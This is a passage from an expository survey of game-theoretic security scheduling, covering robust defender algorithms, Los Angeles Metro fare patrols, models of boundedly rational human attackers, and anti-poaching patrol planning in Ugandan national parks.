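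Solving the program exactly at first took 3,948 seconds for 80 targets with errors of 0.1. Like HUNTER, the solver discards any partial choice that cannot beat the best result found so far, so starting with a good guarantee saves a great deal of work. Yin and colleagues offer two ways to find such a guarantee. One of them, a-RECON, drops the min and max that keep coverage between 0 and 1, which makes the problem stricter but leaves fewer whole-number variables. Starting from its guarantee cut the total time to 52 seconds.

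i-RECON cut it to 22 seconds. It starts from ISG's two ways of making a target safe and adds a margin for error to each: α to the coverage that secures G there, and α + β to the coverage that keeps the attacker away. The defender needs only the smaller of the two amounts, but the choice between them is what makes the problem hard. i-RECON avoids the choice by holding the difference between the two amounts at its value from the previous round. This leaves only linear programs to solve, and their solution supplies the difference for the next round. The guarantee never falls from one round to the next. With i-RECON's result as a starting point, the exact solver examined about 28,000 partial choices instead of 7.6 million.

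### The price of caution

Guarding against the worst case can lower the defender's average reward when the worst case seldom happens. Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watches the defender's postings a fixed number of times, estimates the coverage from those observations, and strikes the target that looks best. In games with ten targets and 100 observations, RECON gave the defender an average reward of 0.56 with both limits set at 0.01. With both limits at 0.1, the average fell to −0.73, below COBRA's −0.15.

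The limit of 0.01 did better even though the attacker's errors must have exceeded it constantly. After 100 observations, his estimate of a coverage of 0.5 is typically off by about 0.05. The limit of 0.1 was more realistic, but it lowered the defender's payoff in every game to protect her from errors that rarely combined to hurt her. It also protected her from execution errors, which reduces her payoff more than protecting against observation errors, although the simulated guards always carried out the plan. A defender who cares about her average payoff should therefore choose α and β by testing several values in simulation, rather than by using the largest error she can imagine.

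In some games the defender may not need to allow for observation error. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal against Diligent Attackers* proves that in zero-sum security games, a defender who assumes a perfectly informed attacker does almost as well as possible once the attacker has made a reasonable number of observations. This fits the earlier point that ties are harmless in zero-sum games, but it does not apply to games like the two-target one.

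### Several kinds of error at once

RECON assumes that the attacker's payoffs are known exactly, and ISG assumes the same of the coverage. Allowing for one kind of error gives little protection if both occur. Suppose that in the two-target game the attacker values each unguarded target at between 0.8 and 1.2, and also misperceives coverage by up to 0.1. Under ISG's schedule, which covers target 1 with probability just under 0.45, the attacker may still strike target 2 and leave the defender with about −4.5. RECON's schedule covers target 1 with probability just under 0.4, and the attacker may again strike target 2, leaving her with about −4. If she plans to cover target 1 with probability just under 0.35, she is safe from both errors together and gets almost 3.5.

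Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, built URAC, an algorithm for such combinations of uncertainty. It computes the lowest and highest payoffs the attacker could expect from each target, given the payoff intervals and the errors in executing and observing the coverage. It can also allow for an attacker who does not always choose the best target. This attacker need only be at least as likely to attack one target as another when the first is certain to give him a higher expected payoff.

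For example, suppose the least the attacker could expect from target 1 is more than the most he could expect from target 2, while target 3 might be better or worse than either. A perfectly rational attacker never strikes target 2, but the less reliable attacker may, though no more often than he strikes target 1. URAC finds the schedule that does best against the most damaging attack pattern that meets this condition.

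Nguyen and colleagues compared worst-case payoffs in games with six targets, payoffs uncertain by 0.1 either way, and α and β both at 0.01. URAC averaged 0.19, ISG −0.06 and RECON −0.26, even though the researchers had tuned ISG and RECON to score as well as possible. URAC was certain to score highest on this measure. URAC is slow because it must consider every pair of targets in both directions. With larger errors, it took 85 seconds to solve a game with only nine targets.

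A faster algorithm, δ-ORAC, does not allow for irrational choices but still handles payoff intervals and both coverage errors. It searches for the highest achievable guarantee as ISG does, stopping at precision δ. With 320 targets, it took 0.05 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for i-RECON. It also gave better schedules on the problem RECON was built for, with exact payoffs and errors of up to 0.05. At 320 targets, it guaranteed −3.54, while i-RECON, run without the exact solver, guaranteed −3.84. δ-ORAC has made RECON obsolete for a defender who faces a rational attacker and can send any guard to any target.

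### When an interruption changes the rest of the patrol

All these methods treat an execution error as a gap between two probabilities. That makes sense when a guard's only task is to stand at one terminal all day, but on a patrol with several stages, a delay at one stage can make later ones impossible. Jiang, Yin and colleagues point out in *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* that the earlier robust methods covered only one-shot games, in which this cannot happen.

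Execution errors were a serious problem on the Los Angeles Metro. Its stations had no ticket barriers, so sheriff's deputies checked fares at random on trains and platforms. A program called TRUSTS gave each team a list of trains to catch and stations to check. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports that interruptions such as arrests and citations disrupted four of the first five trial patrols. A team that missed its train had no instructions for the rest of the shift.

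Their solution models each patrol as a Markov decision process, which lists the situations a team might be in (here, a station and a time), the actions available in each, and the probability of every outcome. For example, a team that tries to reach the next station might succeed with probability 0.9 and stay where it is with probability 0.1. The computer calculates how likely the team should be to take each action in each situation, then randomly draws a complete set of instructions, one for every station and time the team might reach. After a delay, the deputies look up their current station and time and continue from there.

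The opponents in this game are the riders. Each type of rider travels a fixed route and evades the $1.50 fare if the expected fine is lower. With a $100 fine, that means evading when the chance of being caught is below 1.5 per cent. The police maximize revenue from fares and fines, so the game is zero-sum, and a linear program solved it within an hour on each of the four lines tested. As a simplification, the program can count the same evader as caught more than once on a trip. This had little effect in simulation, where the resulting patrols earned over 99 per cent of the program's upper bound on revenue.

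The simulations also compared the new patrols with fixed TRUSTS schedules on the Red Line. As the chance of a ten-minute delay at each step rose from zero to 25 per cent, revenue fell by 3.6 per cent with the new patrols. With the fixed schedules, it fell by 75 per cent if delayed teams gave up and by 37 per cent if they continued at random.

Nobody knew the real probabilities of delay, so Delle Fave and colleagues generated many models with delays of up to 30 minutes, computed a patrol policy for each, and tested every policy on the other models. They again applied the maximin criterion, using the policy with the highest worst-case revenue.

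A field trial followed on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day the sheriff's department picked two deputies at random to patrol the line. They followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniformly random ones on the other ten, without knowing which was which. The game-theoretic schedules produced 15.52 captures (warnings, citations and arrests) per half hour, compared with 9.55 for the random ones. The deputies never chose to override the game-theoretic schedules, but they overrode the random ones on eight of the ten days to go somewhere more promising, so the random schedules' result partly reflects the deputies' own judgment.

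The trial provides weaker evidence about interruptions than the simulations do, because both kinds of schedule came with instructions for what to do after a delay. The deputies needed these instructions 18 times on the game-theoretic days, so the feature was useful, but the difference in captures must come from something else. It most likely comes from the number of people checked, which was 97 per half hour with the better schedules and 61 with the others. In both groups, about 16 in every 100 passengers checked were evading the fare, so the better schedules mostly sent the deputies to busier places.

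The trial was also too short for riders to learn the patrol pattern, so it tested the schedules as maximin strategies against riders who had not studied them. Delle Fave and colleagues had no time to try the obvious alternative of posting deputies permanently at the most crowded stations. Fixed posts might have caught as many people over 21 days, although regular riders would eventually have learned where to expect the deputies.

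## Does the attacker watch, and does he respond optimally?

The riders on the Blue Line had too little time to learn the patrol pattern, and other attackers may skip surveillance because it takes resources and is risky. The defender can't influence attackers who haven't observed the schedule by committing to it, so the Nash equilibrium fits them better than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE).

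The leader usually doesn't know whether the attacker watches her strategy before acting. In the small game of rows and columns, this means she can't tell which strategy to play, because her SSE strategy is to choose between her two rows with equal probability, while her Nash equilibrium strategy is always to play a.

### One schedule for both kinds of attacker

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in many security games, every SSE strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, so the defender doesn't have to choose between the two. They call a set of targets that a guard can protect in one assignment a schedule. The result holds if every subset of a schedule is also a schedule.

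The proof uses a third kind of strategy, minimax, which reduces the attacker's best available payoff to its lowest possible value, E. Unlike maximin and minimax regret, minimax ignores the defender's own payoffs.

The defender's Nash strategies are exactly her minimax strategies. This is a classic result for zero-sum games, and Korzhyk and colleagues extend it to security games by constructing a zero-sum version in which the defender's payoffs are the attacker's with the sign reversed. Suppose the attacker strikes target i with probability aᵢ. An extra unit of coverage there is worth aᵢ(Dᵢᶜ − Dᵢᵘ) to the defender in the original game and aᵢ(Aᵢᵘ − Aᵢᶜ) in the zero-sum version. Rescaling the attack probabilities by the ratio of the two brackets gives her the same preferences among schedules in both games. The attacker's payoffs don't change, so he is still willing to attack the same targets.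 Each equilibrium of one game therefore corresponds to an equilibrium of the other with the same coverage.

It remains to show that an SSE strategy also holds the attacker to E. If it left him with more, the defender could start from a minimax schedule and remove coverage from the targets in the SSE's attack set until each was worth slightly more than E to him. He would attack one of these, since no other target would be worth more than E. Each would be worth less to him than under the SSE, so it would have more coverage than it did there, and the defender would do better whichever one he picked. The SSE strategy therefore couldn't have been her best. The condition on schedules is needed when she removes coverage, because a guard must be able to drop one target and keep protecting the others.

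The game may have several Nash equilibria, but the defender doesn't need to know which one the attacker is playing. Korzhyk and colleagues show that her strategy from any equilibrium is also a best reply to his strategy from any other. They also consider an attacker who sees the coverage with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. If a strategy is an equilibrium strategy both when he always sees the coverage and when he never does, it is one for every p, so she doesn't need to estimate p.

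Los Angeles airport meets the condition because each dog team or checkpoint protects a single target. Air marshals don't meet it, since a marshal who flies out and back protects both flights. In principle he could protect only one by travelling as an ordinary passenger on the other, but he would have to commit to not intervening if it were hijacked, and the attacker would have to believe him.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong, in which one guard protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

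| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| Targets 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If she covers the first pair with probability c, the attacker expects 5 − 3c from target 1 and 4 − c from target 2, so he is willing to attack target 1 only if c is at most 0.5. In the SSE, c is 0.5 and her expected payoff is 9.5. Her guard spends the other half of the time at two targets that nobody would attack, because covering the first pair more often would make the attacker switch to target 2.

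That makes no sense against an attacker who isn't watching. The only Nash strategy covers the first pair with probability 1. The attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2.

In this game, the defender loses much less by wrongly assuming that the attacker watches than by wrongly assuming that he doesn't. If she plays the SSE strategy against an attacker who strikes target 2 without watching, she gets −2.5 instead of −2. If she plays the Nash strategy against an attacker who does watch, she gets −2 instead of 9.5. A defender in doubt should therefore lean towards the SSE, at least in this game.

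Such games seem to be rare when the attacker strikes only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. When guards had to protect two or three targets at once, the SSE strategy generally failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and this share fell to zero as the number of schedules grew. This is reassuring for the air marshals, who mostly fly pairs of flights and have many pairs to choose from.

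Attackers who strike several targets at once are a more serious problem, because with two or three simultaneous attacks the strategies often differed, even when each guard protected a single target. In one of the paper's examples, a defender with one guard faces an attacker who hits two of three targets. She loses 11 points if he attacks target 1, or 10 if the guard is there. She loses 3 points for an attack on either of the other targets, or nothing if it is guarded. Against an attacker who watches, she covers target 1 two-thirds of the time, which diverts him to the other two and limits her average total loss to 5. Against one who doesn't watch, a guard at target 1 doesn't deter him and reduces her loss by only a point, so the Nash strategy never covers it, and she loses an average of 12.5. Korzhyk and colleagues leave open what she should do if she doesn't know whether he watches.

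Even where the theorem holds and the defender's SSE strategy is also a Nash strategy, her payoff can differ between the two equilibria. In the two-target game from the start, both strategies cover each target with probability 0.5. Under the SSE this is worth 5, because the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. In the Nash equilibrium the attacker must strike each target half the time, since otherwise the defender would move her guard to the one he favoured. She gets 5 from one target and −5 from the other, for an average of 0. In the harsher version, with payoffs of −990 and −1,000 at target 2, the Nash value is −495.

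The theorem also assumes that an attacker who can't see the coverage works out the equilibrium, which requires him to know the defender's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify in practice. If the attacker instead strikes target 2 for reasons of his own, the 0.5 schedule gives the defender −5, while a permanent guard there would have given 0. Neither model covers an attacker who sees the coverage imperfectly, which is the case RECON was built for.

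### Attackers who settle for less than the best target

People can see the coverage perfectly and still choose badly. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, dealt with this in COBRA, whose full name is Combined Observability and Bounded Rationality Assumption. It assumes that the attacker may strike any target whose value to him is within ε of the best, and it maximizes the defender's worst payoff over those targets:

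max over x of min { Dᵢ(xᵢ) : Aᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ maxⱼ Aⱼ(xⱼ) − ε }

In the two-target game, the defender has to make target 2 worse for the attacker than target 1 by more than ε. She must therefore cover target 1 with probability below 0.5 − ε/4, which guarantees her almost 5 − 2.5ε. When ε is 0.4, she is guaranteed almost 4, the same as RECON guarantees for an observation error of 0.1. The guarantees match because misjudging both coverages by 0.1 can change the attacker's comparison of the two targets by 0.4.

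In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) argue that the main advantage of such a rule is that the defender needn't know why the attacker falls short of his best choice. They prove that, except in degenerate games, allowing for small shortfalls lowers the leader's payoff by a correspondingly small amount. They also note that the variant Pita and colleagues used sometimes has no exact solution. In the two-target game, for example, the defender can get as close as she likes to 0.5 − ε/4, but when she reaches it, target 2 is exactly ε worse and counts as a possible choice again. Gan and colleagues exclude targets that are exactly ε worse, which guarantees a solution, though in general Stackelberg games even a close approximation is NP-hard to find.

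Pita and colleagues tested their approach on people who played the attacker. According to Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), schedules designed for a perfectly rational attacker did poorly in those tests and in a further series in 2011. The 2011 series favoured a new algorithm, BRQR, which replaces COBRA's fixed tolerance with a model of how people choose. In this model, called quantal response, the attacker strikes target i with a probability proportional to

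exp(λ Aᵢ(xᵢ))

In a quantal response model, the attacker is more likely to choose a better target, but he has some chance of choosing any of them. The parameter λ measures how rational he is. He chooses at random when λ is zero and approaches perfect rationality as λ grows.

### Robust rules or models of human choice

A robust method called MATCH, which Pita and others published in 2012, then overtook BRQR. If the attacker departs from his best choice, MATCH ensures that the defender loses at most k times what he loses by the mistake. It does this without predicting what he will do. In the two-target game with k = 1, she covers target 1 with probability 1/12 and expects a payoff of 0.83. If he mistakenly strikes target 2, they each lose 1.67. A larger k lets her take more risk. At k = 5, she covers target 1 with probability 0.25 and expects 2.5.

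MATCH did significantly better than BRQR across more than 100 games. The researchers then chose 15 games in which MATCH had clearly done better and refitted BRQR's λ to people's choices in each, but MATCH still did better. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, suspected that BRQR did worse because its formula uses expected payoff, which people may not calculate.

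Their replacement, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), makes the probability of an attack on target i proportional to

exp(w₁xᵢ + w₂Aᵢᵘ + w₃Aᵢᶜ)

In SUQR, the attacker weighs a target's coverage, reward and penalty separately and adds them up. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues fitted the weights to 33 people's choices in ten games and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Coverage matters most, since raising a target's coverage by 0.1 cuts the odds that the attacker chooses it over any given other target by 63 per cent, and offsetting that takes about 2.7 extra points of reward. SUQR's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51 per cent of 100 other games, compared with 8 per cent for the old formula.

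In 2013, Nguyen and colleagues compared MATCH with SU-BRQR, which computes the best schedule against a SUQR attacker. In their experiments, 547 people played an online game modelled on the airport's eight terminals, for a total of 11,102 plays. Players saw each target's coverage, reward and penalty, then chose one target to attack. They were paid a dollar plus a bonus that depended on their results. The experiments used 22 sets of payoffs, and the table shows how many sets each method did better on at the 5 per cent significance level.

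| Attackers | Targets | SU-BRQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, original weights | 24 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, refitted weights | 24 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. They came closer to perfect rationality than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77. SU-BRQR still beat the standard schedule, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, on all 22 sets of payoffs, 19 of them significantly.

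A model of human choice is worth having when the defender has data on similar people in a similar game. SUQR's lead over MATCH shrank when either the people or the size of the game changed, though refitting SUQR restored its lead in the larger game. The lead also shrank, to five wins against three, when Nguyen and colleagues used the SUQR utilities in MATCH and tuned k, but MATCH then depended on the same behavioural data as SUQR.

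The margins are probably larger than they would be in a typical game, because the researchers chose payoffs for which the competing schedules were unlike each other. Participants also saw the exact coverage on screen, so the experiments tested how people respond to a schedule they already know, not how well they would learn it by surveillance.

### Poachers who react to patrols

A defender who faces repeated attacks can learn from them. In *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia describe how she can find a nearly optimal schedule without knowing the attacker's payoffs, by trying schedules and watching where he strikes. The number of trials grows only moderately with the number of targets, but the method assumes that he always responds optimally to the current coverage. Models of human choice drop that assumption. *Learning bounded rationality models of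 the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* points out that early models of this kind used data on past attacks but did not account for how attackers adapt to their own successes and failures.

Poachers seem to adapt to patrols. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021), Xu, Perrault and colleagues studied seven years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers were less likely to find illegal activity in a square-kilometre cell if they had patrolled it more in the previous period, and more likely if they had patrolled the neighbouring cells more. The researchers concluded that patrols deter poachers but partly push them into neighbouring cells. Some of the apparent deterrence may instead come from rangers removing snares they would otherwise have found in the next period. But rangers remove only an estimated 10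 per cent of snares, and removal wouldn't explain the rise in neighbouring cells.

Today's patrol therefore affects next month's poaching, and the defender needs a plan for the whole season. Xu and colleagues designed MIRROR to make one when she knows only a range for how attractive each cell is to poachers. It minimizes the largest regret, measured in wildlife left at the end, and like MIRAGE it builds up a list of difficult cases:

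1. Find the best random mix of the patrol plans on the list, given the poacher behaviours on it.
2. Use reinforcement learning, which improves a plan by trial and error in a simulator, to find a better reply to those behaviours.
3. Use it again to find the behaviour within the ranges that would cause the current mix the most regret.
4. Add the new plans and the new behaviour to the list, and repeat until neither search finds an improvement.

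The proof that the method converges assumes that its searches find the true optimum, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. In every setting of a simulator built from the Ugandan data, with 25 to 100 cells, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret of the methods tested. Xu and colleagues did not test it in the park.

MIRROR describes poachers with a simple formula and a range for each unknown. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security*, replaced the formula with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. It learns to turn random noise into plausible maps of next month's poaching, given last month's patrols. Because the model may be wrong, their algorithm, DiffOracle, prepares for the worst distribution within a set distance of the learned one. If p(z) is the learned probability of a poaching map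 z, and U(z) is the defender's expected payoff if it occurs, the worst distribution is proportional to

p(z) exp(−θ U(z))

Bad outcomes become more likely than the model predicts, but impossible ones stay impossible. Sinha's penalty for risk-averse players leads to the same reweighting.

On records from Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, the diffusion model's squared forecasting error was 23.46, compared with 24.21 for the next-best method and 24.40 for linear regression. Across real and synthetic data and two patrol budgets, DiffOracle's average regret was 62 to 74 per cent lower than that of patrols planned as if the forecast were certain. Those patrols used the same diffusion model, so the reduction came from the robust planning. The evidence for the diffusion model itself is its 3 or 4 per cent lower forecasting error.

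Later work weakens that case. Kong, Wang, Emogor and colleagues, in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence whose authors also include Xu and Tambe, point out that DiffOracle ignores imperfect detection. Rangers miss well-hidden snares, so a record of no poaching may mean only that nobody found any. Their forecasting model, WildFlow, separates the probability r that poachers were active in a cell from the probability pⱼ that patrol visit j would detect them. The chance of finding nothing is then

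(1 − r) + r (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If there is a 0.4 probability that poachers are active, and each of two visits has a 0.3 chance of detecting them if they are, rangers find nothing about 80 per cent of the time. After two visits that find nothing, the probability that poachers were active has fallen only to 0.25.

WildFlow also starts from a linear model's forecast instead of random noise, because each park has little useful data. Kong and colleagues scored the forecasts from 0 to 1 on how well they picked out the cells where rangers found something. WildFlow averaged 0.411 at Murchison Falls and 0.205 at Queen Elizabeth, against 0.384 and 0.186 for the best alternatives. Without the detection component, its Murchison average drops to about 0.30. A diffusion model with the same detection component scored 0.347 and 0.155, below plain logistic regression in both parks. The researchers attribute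 this to unstable training and the model's need for large amounts of data.

All these results for DiffOracle and WildFlow come from historical or synthetic data. Researchers can check a forecast against old records, but they can't learn from those records how poachers would have reacted to patrols that never took place. Tambe's group tested older forecasting models in field trials of one month and five months. For WildFlow, Kong and colleagues plan pilots at Murchison Falls and at Cross River National Park in Nigeria. Rangers will patrol areas of high, medium and low predicted risk with similar effort, without knowing which is which, and the researchers will count the snares found per kilometre.
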